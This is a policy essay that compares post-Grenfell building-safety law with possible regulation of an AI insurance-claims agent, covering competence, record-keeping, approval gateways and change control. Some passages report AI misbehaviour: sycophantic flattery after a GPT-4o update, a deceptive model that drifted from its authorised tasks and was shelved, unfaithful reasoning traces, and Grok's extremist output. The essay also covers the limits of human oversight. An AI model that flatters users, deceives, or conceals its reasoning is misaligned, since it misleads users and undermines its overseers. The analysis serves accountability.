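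Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. An insurer that gives a reviewer 96 seconds for each refusal may therefore be allowing too little time to find errors.

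Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although participants rated their own skill and only seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. On this evidence, C should choose reviewers who know insurance claims well, even if they know little about AI.

People also seem to lose their vigilance quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but C's reviewers will see very long runs of correct decisions from an agent that is usually right.

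Medical experiments have tested training and seniority more directly. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some to receive advice containing serious errors, and those physicians reasoned significantly worse. Because all the physicians took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but it evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice.

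*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that more advanced training gave strong protection, but it involved only about 20 trainee doctors. Expertise clearly helps, but how much probably depends on the task and on how convincing the AI is.

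Giving reviewers more to read may not help. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out an agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight works only if people can "independently see into the loop", whereas present agents determine how their work is shown. C's competence therefore depends partly on what B lets C's reviewers see.

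Most of these studies used artificial tasks, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies as a weakness of the field. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) is closer to real work. In three experiments, the human supervisor detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The supervisor rarely fixed anything, but did notice problems that agents could fix. For example, the supervisor saw that the agents were measuring on a coarser grid than their settings allowed, and an agent then corrected the code. C's staff could help in the same way by spotting an odd pattern of refusals that only B or A can fix.

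C's executive should allow for missed errors when deciding how many refusals to re-examine. If 3% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 100 gives a 95% chance of finding a mistake only if reviewers recognise every one in the sample. If they recognise only 39%, as the programmers did, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.39)^100, or about 69%. C would then need a sample of about 255 for a 95% chance. Claims handlers may do better or worse than programmers. C can find out by planting wrong refusals in the queue and counting how many the handlers catch.

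### Competence as knowing when to refuse

A supporter of the building model could reply that competence has never required perfect foresight. Under the building regulations, competence already includes refusing work beyond one's abilities, and AI firms could prove theirs in the same way. A would show that it uses the best available tests, invites outsiders to check them and holds back a model whose results it can't interpret. B would refuse to sell the agent for uses it hasn't tested. C would return claims to its staff when the agent's decisions started to look wrong.

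This works quite well for B and C. Claims handling is a limited job in which experts can usually agree on the right answer, and C can do the work another way if it switches the agent off. But people can refuse only what they recognise as beyond them, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. B and C should therefore fix their stopping points in advance, such as a certain rise in refusals or number of successful appeals. The participants readily identified faults when a check failed in front of them, and a fixed limit gives reviewers the same kind of signal.

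The reply is weaker for A. A can set limits in advance too, but only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for. A also has more to lose by refusing, because this may delay a release while competitors go ahead.

A legislature could not simply copy the building rule for A either. That rule forbids a firm from accepting work unless it is competent to make the result comply. If A had to produce a model that behaves safely in every use, no developer could honestly claim to be competent, and the rule would amount to a ban on frontier models. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature that wants these models in use will have to accept proof that A tests carefully, stops when its own limits require it and tells B what A doesn't know. The assessor should state on any certificate that it covers only these practices. Otherwise B may treat the certificate as proof that the model is safe,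 much as the firms at Grenfell trusted the panels because other buildings had them.

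## The information record that follows a building or a model

A company that deploys an AI model sees only what the developer publishes about it, and the company's insurer depends on what the company passes on. The owner of a new tower similarly relies on the builders to say what is inside the walls. Building law deals with this through the golden thread, a digital record that dutyholders must keep, update and hand over. According to CIBSE Journal, Hackitt had found that safety information was "often incomplete or held in paper form" and that the people who needed it could not get it.

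### What goes into the golden thread

*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* require the client to start the record by arranging an electronic store and giving the designers and contractors access so that they can maintain it. Before construction starts, the client must put in the design, the fire statement from the planning application, the plans the regulator approved and the evidence that those plans comply with building regulations. During the work, the client adds every controlled change, even those not carried out, and a notice whenever a new principal designer or principal contractor takes over. Earlier versions of a document stay in the store.

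The client must keep all this accurate, up to date and secure, in a form that it can transfer without losing data. Readers must be able to understand it, so any key goes with the files, and the terminology should be consistent. A principal designer or principal contractor who needs information must receive it as soon as reasonably practicable. Anyone who changes an entry must follow a procedure that records their name and the date. The construction lawyer Savage (2026) points out in *Changes to the dutyholder regime during design and construction* that the regulations do not prescribe a storage method.

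Once people move in, each accountable person keeps the record for their own part of the building. The standards for the record, set by *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Management of Safety Risks etc) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023), are nearly the same as before. *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.) (England) Regulations 2024* (2024) lists the contents, which include the safety case report, the evacuation strategy, the latest risk assessments and a list of fire safety measures with the location of each. Where fire safety law requires a record of the design and materials of the external walls, the record includes that as well. Accountable persons must keep records of repairs, complaints and reported safety occurrences for seven years.

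Plans of the building as first built stay in the record permanently, if the accountable person can obtain them. For most other documents, the latest version is enough, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.)* (2024), which the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities wrote for Parliament.

Several of these rules closely address what went wrong at Grenfell. In its drafts, Exova kept leaving the external walls to a later version. The client must now have the approved plans and supporting evidence in the store before work starts. Nobody sent Exova the details of the cladding, but a project's designers and contractors now share one store. No firm would admit to choosing the panels, and a log of who changed the specification and when would make such a choice harder to deny. The Inquiry's first report, in 2019,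 found that the fire brigade had almost no useful information about the tower. Accountable persons must now give the fire service certain information without waiting for a request.

A client could still have filed the manufacturers' misleading certificates in perfect order.

### Handover and access

On completion, the client hands over a copy of its application for a completion certificate and the documents that go with it. The files must keep their original structure, with every index and key. An accountable person who later passes the record to a successor must also tell the regulator who the successor is.

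The owner of an older tower may have little information about the building to pass on. Hackitt recommended that dutyholders record what is missing and how they plan to obtain it. An owner who does not know what is in the walls should at least be aware of the gap and explain what precautions they have taken in the meantime.

Readers see different parts of the record. The regulator can see everything. Other accountable persons, the fire service, clients planning building work and residents get what the regulations list for them, subject to three exceptions that DLUHC explains:

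- An accountable person may withhold from residents details of how a safety device works or how to interfere with it.
- It may withhold commercially sensitive material, unless the reader needs it to understand or manage the building's safety risks.
- It must remove other people's personal data from what residents receive. Professionals can have personal data if they cannot manage the risks without it.

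Ministers narrowed the second exception, putting safety ahead of commercial confidentiality, because only about half of those who answered the government's consultation supported the proposed exemptions. A dutyholder who discloses information under these rules does not breach any duty of confidence, so a supplier cannot use a secrecy clause to prevent the disclosure.

### A record for the claims agent

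Software firms were keeping change logs long before the Grenfell fire. Construction Management, a trade magazine, noted after Hackitt's review that software developers record what they change and why, and called for the same records for people's homes. B therefore probably has a good history of its own code, but it has no such history of A's model, and no firm has one for the whole chain.

The table sets out what that record would need. Each firm would keep its own entries, and version numbers would link them. The regulator could read every entry, so the last column lists only the other readers.

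| Entry | Who keeps it | Contents in the claims case | Other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and hash | A | Version number, dates in service, a code identifying the weights, and the software and settings that run them | B and C |
| Training summary | A | Types and dates of data, computation used, later training | B, in outline |
| Evaluations | A for the model, B for the agent, C for its own claims | Each test, its date, the version tested, the result and who ran it | The next firm in the chain |
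| Known failure modes | A and B | For example, applying exclusions too broadly in long policies | B and C |
| Safeguards | A and B | What each filter or limit should prevent, and known ways round it | B and C, without the ways round |
| System instructions | Whoever writes them | The full text that tells the model how to behave, with dates | The next firm, where it affects safety |
| Tools | B | What the agent can read, send or pay, and who allowed it | C |
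| Changes and reasons | Each firm | The old and new versions, who made the change, when and why | The next firm |
| Named dutyholders | Each firm | The company and its responsible executive | Everyone, including D |
| Downstream integrations | A lists B; B lists C | Whom to warn about a fault | None |
| Operating logs | C in full; A and B in part | Documents read, steps taken, decision, versions used and human approval | D, for D's own claim |

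The hash in the first row is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different code, so two firms can check that they mean the same weights without sending each other the files. B cannot calculate the hash of a model that stays on A's servers, so an assessor would have to confirm that A is running the model it has recorded. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check its hash, so this entry is easier to verify for open models than for hosted ones.

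The version entry needs to cover the software and settings used to run a model as well as its weights, because identical weights can behave differently. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that ran Anthropic's Claude models caused them to give some users worse answers. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one model. A record of the weights alone would have contained no change to investigate.

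An AI record should also keep old versions, as the golden thread does during construction. The looser rule for occupied buildings makes sense because an inspector checks the wall as it is now, but an investigator looking into D's claim needs the version that produced the refusal, which A may have replaced the following week.

Firms should write each entry when the event happens. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. A's engineers will not reliably remember in November what they knew about an update in March, and by then their lawyers may be involved.

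B could also follow Hackitt's advice on gaps. For example, if B recorded that "A has not told us how the model performs on policies longer than 50 pages", C could keep long policies away from the agent.

### What AI firms already write down

The EU AI Act requires much of A's share. A must keep technical documentation on its model's architecture, training and data, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. If the model poses systemic risk, A must add its evaluation results and a description of its adversarial testing. B is entitled to less, and the minimum information it must receive does not include test results.

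The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides a Model Documentation Form for these duties. The form is probably the closest counterpart to the golden thread, because it separates what goes to the AI Office, to national authorities and to firms like B. Developers that sign the code promise to keep the form up to date and to retain earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. They also use the form to give evidence of the model's identity, where available, such as a hash if they distribute the file.

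The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. B would have to keep its technical documentation for ten years, but B and C would have to keep the logs under their control for only six months, unless another law required longer. These duties are not yet in force and probably won't cover the claims agent. Six months is also much shorter than the six years a policyholder in England generally has to sue an insurer for breach of contract. If Britain copied the EU's periods, a court could have the technical documentation but no record of what the model did with D's claim.

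Laboratories also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and safeguards at release. The cards are often long and candid, but the laboratory chooses what to include. B's agent may also have been using a different version of the model when it refused D.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable parts list. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing software components, both have extensions for models and datasets. C could use such a list to learn that B's agent runs on A's model, much as a landlord could search a building's golden thread for a panel that the manufacturer has recalled. C would still need other entries to find out how the model behaves and who is responsible for it.

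Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, want developers to start recording much earlier. Before training, a developer would document the model's intended capabilities and its risks. During development, it would record every capability it discovered and every safety measure it took. Each major release would have its own safety case, covering any unexpected capabilities that appeared in training. The proposal draws on aviation, where software standards require documentation throughout a program's life. Kierans and colleagues argue that hospitals cannot judge which uses of an AI system are appropriate without knowing how its maker built and tested it. C has the same problem with the claims agent. A system card might leave out that A had known for months about the weakness on long policies, but a record begun in training might include it.

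They also argue that such records reduce a developer's exposure to liability, because the developer can use them to show that it took care. This is true of a developer that acted on what it found. A's lawyers may worry more about a dated note of a weakness that A decided not to fix, and advise engineers to write less. The building regulations ease a similar fear by generally preventing prosecutors from using a firm's report of a safety occurrence as evidence against it. An AI statute might need to give similar protection to entries on known failure modes, but not to a developer that fails to make them.

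In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. Computer-readable legal instruments would control what the system may do while it runs.

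In the claims case, A's model, B's agent and C's installation could each have an entry in the register, and D could find the company behind each one. The register would be a good way to keep the table's entry for named dutyholders, and could link that entry to a real power to withdraw the agent's permission. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical validation as an open question. Until most firms join, D will learn little from a missing entry.

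### Weights are not drawings

A model's weights are a more complete record than any drawing of a building, because they contain everything the model learned, but nobody can tell from them why the agent refused D.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and C should log it, though it is not a dependable explanation of the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether the written reasoning mentioned a hint when the model had used it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more, but an investigator would have to test the model concerned before relying on that.

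Running the claim again is better evidence, although the agent may not give the same answer twice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times, on a setting that should remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests from many customers together, and the size of the group slightly alters the arithmetic. He rewrote parts of the software and got 1,000 identical answers, but the model ran more slowly. A is unlikely to slow its service for every customer just to make investigations easier.

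An investigator can work around this by repeating the test. Suppose the model refuses D's claim in 6 of 100 runs before A's update and in 60 of 100 after it. At least (60 − 6) ÷ 60, or 90%, of the updated model's refusals would not have happened with the earlier model. This is much stronger evidence than an engineer's opinion, though it does not prove that the update caused D's particular refusal.

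The comparison is possible only if both versions still exist. Anthropic, for example, gives business customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and D might complain after the model has been retired. In November 2025 the company promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the models' possible welfare, but not evidence in disputes. The promise does not give B or a court a right to run an old model, and it would not protect the weights if the company failed.

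Storing a model's weights costs much less than keeping the model ready for customers to use. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A statute could therefore require A to store each version, with the software needed to run it, for as long as somebody could bring a claim, and to run it only when an investigator asks. The statute would also have to cover insolvency. Building law requires an accountable person to tell the regulator if a liquidator or similar official takes over its affairs. A could have a similar duty, with an independent custodian ready to take the weights.

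### Secrets, privacy and the ChatGPT logs

A has some fair reasons to withhold entries from B, because training details help competitors and a list of ways around a safeguard helps attackers. The building law's exceptions suit both cases fairly well. A could keep its training methods from B, but would have to disclose a weakness that B needs to know about to make the agent safe, even if it is commercially embarrassing. A could also withhold the method for defeating a filter, just as an accountable person can withhold the way to disable a safety device. The regulator would still see both the training methods and the method for defeating the filter.

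The regulator should probably inspect the most sensitive entries on A's own systems, because a central file of every developer's known weaknesses would be an obvious target for thieves. Hackitt also left the building record with dutyholders and gave the regulator access when needed.

Privacy is a bigger problem for AI, because a golden thread is mostly about a building, whereas C's logs are about people like D and may include their medical history. The need for evidence can conflict badly with privacy. In May 2025 an American court hearing copyright claims over ChatGPT by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI, which normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order made it break its promises to users. The order did not cover its Enterprise customers.

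OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers had good reason to ask, because the logs might contain evidence of copying and OpenAI was routinely deleting them. The users were not parties to the case, and many had presumably thought that OpenAI would erase the conversations they deleted.

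A statute could avoid much of this by specifying what each firm keeps, for how long and for what purpose. C already holds a file on D's claim, so it could keep the full log there for the six years in which D can sue. A and B would keep only the time, the version numbers and a hash of each exchange. If D complained, C would produce the log, and A and B could use their hashes to check that nobody had altered it.

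Storage space is not a serious obstacle. If each claim produces 50,000 tokens of text, or about 200 kilobytes, 3,000 claims a week add up to roughly 31 gigabytes a year.

Under this arrangement, A could not search its customers' conversations for signs of a wider fault. When Anthropic investigated its three faults in 2025, its privacy controls stopped engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the problem. B and C would therefore have to send A examples of wrong refusals, with personal details removed, soon after finding them.

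### Tracing D's refusal

Suppose the agent refuses D's claim in March, D complains in June, and all three firms have kept the record. An investigator would start with C's log. It would contain the exclusion the agent cited, the documents it had read, and the version numbers of the agent and the model. It would also record the name of the employee who approved the refusal and the 70 seconds they spent on it.

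With those numbers the investigator could find B's entries for that version of the agent, including its instructions, its tools and the date B last tested it on old claims. If that date was in February and A's entries recorded a model update on 2 March, B had not tested the combination that refused D. A's entries would also include the reason for the update and the results of A's tests. If those tests had found more errors on long policies, the investigator could check whether A had warned the firms on its list of integrations. The investigator would have an executive to question at each company, and D would not have needed to know that A existed.

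The record would still lack some of what the investigator wanted. No entry would explain why the model read the exclusion as it did, and running it repeatedly could give only probabilities. A could not have recorded a weakness it had never noticed or the result of a test nobody thought to run. The record for D's claim would not show whether the same update had affected policyholders at other insurers, unless their firms had also reported errors to A. An engineer's spoken warning would also be lost if nobody logged it, though it might have been the most important evidence.

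D would also need a way to see the record. A resident of a tower can ask for the safety case report. The EU proposed a directive that would have let people harmed by high-risk AI obtain evidence about the system, but dropped it in 2025. Kierans and colleagues think it is now unclear whether claimants will have access to such evidence. In Britain, D can already use data protection law to ask C for a copy of the personal data in the log. The copy would not include B's test results or A's reasons for changing the model, so an AI statute would have to give D, or a regulator acting on D's complaint, a right to those entries.

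## Approval before use, and control of later changes

A complete record could show that an update in March led to D's refusal, but D would already have lost the claim. Building law also tries to stop faults before anyone is exposed to them. A new tower has to pass a check before work starts and another before people move in, and the client needs fresh consent for important changes during construction. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a frontier model.

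### The three gateways

Build UK (2026), a construction trade body, describes the gateways as decision points before planning permission, building work and occupation. At gateway 1, the planning authority considers fire safety when deciding whether to grant permission. The Building Safety Regulator makes the other two decisions.

At gateway 2 the client submits documents including its plans, its competence declaration and its arrangements for controlling changes. Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, the regulator must approve the work unless the application is incomplete or too vague, shows that the work would break building regulations, or contains inadequate arrangements for matters such as competence. If the client agrees in writing, the regulator can approve the work on condition that it pauses at a set point until the regulator accepts a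 further document. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, unless it and the client agree to a longer period.

Gateway 3 comes when the work is finished. The regulator inspects the building and checks the as-built plans, the change log, and signed statements from the principal designer and principal contractor that they fulfilled their duties. It has eight weeks to decide whether to issue a completion certificate. The certificate is evidence that the building complies, but not conclusive evidence, so a client can't rely on it alone to settle a dispute about a defect.

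For developer A, gateway 2 would come before training and gateway 3 before release. The check before training would be weaker, because nobody can tell from a training plan whether the model will misread an insurance policy. A building's drawings are more informative, since an engineer can tell from them whether a staircase is wide enough. Before training, the regulator could still check A's security and planned tests, but most of the useful evidence would appear only once the model existed.

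### Changes after approval

Once the regulator has approved a project, any departure from the approved plans or procedures is a "controlled change". The principal contractor must log it before anyone carries it out, with the reasons, the advice people gave, and an explanation of how the building will still comply. The government's guidance, *Making changes to a higher-risk building project*, tells clients who report a change or apply for approval to include advice that disagrees with their proposal. What happens next depends on the kind of change:

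- A recordable change only has to go in the log. Swapping one product for another within the same design specification is an example.
- For a notifiable change, the client must tell the regulator first but can then go ahead without waiting for an answer. Examples include changing the layout of a flat or the number of holes in a wall for pipes. The regulator can ask for more information, and the related work must stop if the regulator decides that the change was really a major one.
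- A major change needs fresh approval, which the regulator should decide on within six weeks. Changes to the external wall, the structure, the escape routes or the fire safety measures are all major. So is a change to any assumption on which the design relied.

The regulator can also specify that a type of change on a particular project is notifiable or major. At Grenfell, the project team replaced the zinc cladding in the early design with the cheaper panels that burned. Today the client would need approval to make that change after gateway 2.

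A client can start emergency repairs before approval if waiting would endanger people, but must tell the regulator as soon as reasonably practicable and apply for a certificate afterwards. In July 2026, ministers proposed changing when approval for these repairs comes, but not the standard the work must meet, according to Wedlake Bell's *Government moves to make higher-risk building safety requirements more proportionate* (2026).

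Sorting work by type has subjected many small, low-risk jobs to the full requirements. The regulations place work on existing buildings in Category A, which requires the full set of documents, or Category B, which requires fewer. The housing ministry's *Improving proportionality and building safety outcomes in building control* (MHCLG, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the regulator had received 1,944 Category A applications for work other than cladding repairs, roughly five times what it expected. A flat owner who replaces one internal fire door needs a Category A application, because fire doors are part of the building's fire protection. The ministry accepts that one door is unlikely to matter much, although replacing a large share of a building's fire doors might. According to CIBSE's *UK Government announces next steps on building safety reform and remediation support*, the government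 has since confirmed that it will redraw the categories.

An AI statute that sorted changes by type would probably be too strict on some changes and too lax on others. It might require a full application for a harmless retraining run but let through a new sentence in the system instructions that changed every answer.

### How long approval takes

The regulator has usually missed its statutory deadlines. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) gives the first official figures, for the 18 months to March 2025. The regulator decided only 45% of gateway 2 applications on time, and only 2% of those for remediation, which mostly means replacing dangerous cladding. It approved 31% of the applications it dealt with, and the rest were invalid, withdrawn or rejected. Almost half of the 2,108 applications were still waiting for a decision, according to the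 interiors trade body FIS (2025).

Waiting times then got worse. By August 2025 the median wait for approval of a new building was 43 weeks, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026).

Applicants and the regulator both contributed to this. Many applications lacked documents the law requires. In *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* (2025), Parry, of the Chartered Institute of Building, lists other causes, including a lack of guidance on what a good application looks like, inconsistent decisions and a shortage of skilled people. Sometimes applicants had included the right information, but case officers couldn't find it.

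In December 2025 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee called the delays "unacceptable", while welcoming the closer scrutiny of tall buildings. *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords* (Tuahene, 2025) reports that the committee had heard repeated complaints of decisions taking more than nine months. The committee found that the delays were holding up safety improvements and the removal of dangerous cladding. Some residents therefore had to keep living with a known fire risk while the regulator checked the plans for removing it. According to Inside Housing's *BSR delays unacceptable and could see government miss 1.5 million homes target*, the committee wanted ministers and the regulator's new leadership to make further reforms if performance did not improve significantly.

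In January 2026 the Building Safety Regulator moved out of the Health and Safety Executive and became a separate body under the housing ministry. Approvals have become faster since then, as the regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows for the 12 weeks to 1 November.

| Application | Statutory time | Median time to approval | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway 2, new building or conversion | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 95% |
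| Gateway 2, remediation of an existing building | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 93% |
| Gateway 2, internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 91% |
| Gateway 3, all work | 8 weeks | 21 weeks | 31 of 42; the other 11 were invalid |

The move probably explains only part of the improvement. The regulator had set up an Innovation Unit for new buildings in August 2025, and Parry reports that the approval rate for new buildings had already reached 73% that November. The remediation figure also includes some very old cases. The regulator is deciding remediation applications from 2026 in 22 to 26 weeks, which is better but still about three times the statutory period.

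Approval rates have improved less than they appear to. The 31% rate for the first 18 months counted invalid and withdrawn applications as failures, but the newer rates leave them out. From April to June, the regulator approved 33 of the 37 new-build applications it decided, or 89%, but another 17 were invalid or withdrawn, so only 61% of the total succeeded (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). If invalid and withdrawn applications are included, the rate for internal works falls from the official 73% to about 32%, and the rate across all three main kinds of work is roughly 40%, up from 31%.

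The regulations give the regulator six weeks to assess a major change, half the time it has for a new building, presumably because an assessor who knows the building has less to read. AI developers would also benefit from a shorter review of changes, since a regulator could concentrate on how a new version differed from the one it had already examined.

### Proposals for approval before an AI release

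The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Britain to require companies to get approval before they provide or deploy AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee would ban the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control. It would leave much of the detail to codes of practice, which would have to specify whether B's claims agent counts as high-risk and whether the agent's approval continues after A changes the model.

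The FRONTIER Act, the leading American bill, relies on disclosure and audit. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and it would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a framework covering catastrophic risks, including how they decide on deployment. The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess them continuously. These organisations would be more independent than A's own staff, but Restrepo does not describe any power for them or the government to approve a release in advance.

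Governments can also have access to a model before release without having the power to block it. Under voluntary agreements, British and American government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before it came out in December 2024. This access helps if the developer acts on what the testers find, but a developer that disagrees with them can release the model anyway.

The best argument for requiring approval is that some releases can't be undone. Once A has published a model's weights, people who downloaded them can keep their copies, whatever a regulator later discovers. Even a hosted model can reach thousands of firms on its first day. Approval would also stop A from releasing a model before producing its evidence, and give A's safety staff a fixed point at which someone outside the company must be satisfied.

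The building gateways have caught real faults as well as missing paperwork. The regulator analysed a selection of the applications it had rejected after the initial paperwork check, and 45% of those for new buildings proposed work that would have broken building regulations. Without gateway 2, some of those buildings would presumably have been built as designed.

One objection to requiring approval is that the regulator would lack an established standard to apply, because general-purpose models have no equivalent of the fire rules for a wall. The regulator might approve whatever passed the tests available that year, and B could mistake the approval for a guarantee, as it could with a certificate of A's competence. A check at release would also come too late to prevent harm that the model caused while A was testing it or using it internally.

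Delay can also make people less safe, as the cladding cases show. An update to A's model might fix a weakness that criminals were already exploiting. If the update needed approval, every customer would remain vulnerable while officials reviewed the application.

Staffing is a more practical objection. In June 2026 the building regulator had more than 330 people a week working on about 1,500 gateway 2 applications. An AI regulator would need much rarer expertise and would have to compete for it. But the workload depends heavily on what needs approval. Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator that examined only their most capable new models and planned releases of weights might have dozens of cases a year. If every change to a filter needed consent, it could easily have more cases than the building regulator.

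A legislature that wants a gate should probably confine it to those few releases. It should also make the regulator publish how long it takes to handle applications, including invalid and withdrawn ones, since developers and safety campaigners would both have reasons to dispute the figures.

Some companies already have their own checks that a model must pass before release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

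A company under commercial pressure can therefore hold back a finished model, and the delay to its next release may be short. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. A competitor with the same results could have released its model, and OpenAI could set a lower standard next year.

### What can change, and who can change it

A tower usually changes through building work, which is easy to notice. The claims agent has several parts that can change, and the firm that relies on a part often doesn't control it.

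| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | A; B, if it fine-tunes the model; anyone, if the weights are open |
| System instructions | Tell the model how to behave | A for its own products; B for the agent; C, if B allows it |
| Filters | Block or alter requests and answers | A and B |
| Tools | Let the agent read files, search or make payments | B; C, when it connects its own systems; outside firms that run a tool |
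| Routing | Chooses which model handles a request | A or B |
| Serving software | Runs the model on A's or a cloud provider's computers | A or the cloud provider |

Only new weights require training. An engineer can change most of the other parts in minutes, and A can change its own parts without altering anything B can see. Each firm may consider its own change minor. For example, C might connect the agent to an old customer database without realising that the agent will treat an out-of-date address as a sign of fraud.

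### Updates that altered behaviour within days

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which made it much more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company approved the update. The training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have rewarded agreeable answers. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

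A regulator that relied on the same test scores would also have approved this update, but one required to read the expert testers' comments might have asked for another week. This is a good reason to copy the building rule that a change application must include dissenting advice. OpenAI later said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

Changes to instructions can have effects at least as large. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, bypassing its review process. It promised to publish the instructions and stop staff changing them without review.

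In July Grok praised Hitler and repeated extremist material from users' posts. xAI blamed a change, live for about 16 hours, to code that supplied the chatbot's instructions, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. A rule that counted only retraining, as the European Commission's test for who becomes a model's provider does, would have missed both changes.

Routing can also fail on its own. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic switch to send each question to a faster or a more thorough model. The switch broke for part of the first day. Although the models did not change, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

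Some updates cause trouble downstream although nothing is wrong with them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same programming problems. The share of answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would hardly notice the marks, but a program that ran the answer directly would stop working. A might record such a change as an improvement in presentation, while B's agent failed on every claim that needed a calculation.

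### Release dates and approval times

Anthropic announced these models, among others, in 2026.

| Model | Date | Days since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations | 7 April | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 153 |

The average gap is 69 days. The real gaps are shorter, because the list leaves out other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and every change to instructions, filters and serving software. The models also differ in size and purpose, so each one does not simply replace the one above it.

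Gateway 3 is the closer comparison for a release, because the regulator examines finished work. If Anthropic had applied for approval on 5 February and the regulator had taken the statutory eight weeks, Opus 4.6 would have come out on 2 April. If approval had taken 21 weeks, as gateway 3 approvals did in the autumn of 2026, it would have come out on 2 July, more than three weeks after Fable 5.

A developer could manage the first delay by starting its application during training and submitting the final test results at the end, as a builder prepares the completion documents while work continues. The second delay would often make the application pointless. It might also encourage developers to hold back changes for one large release, which would be harder to test and reverse than several small ones.

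### The March update

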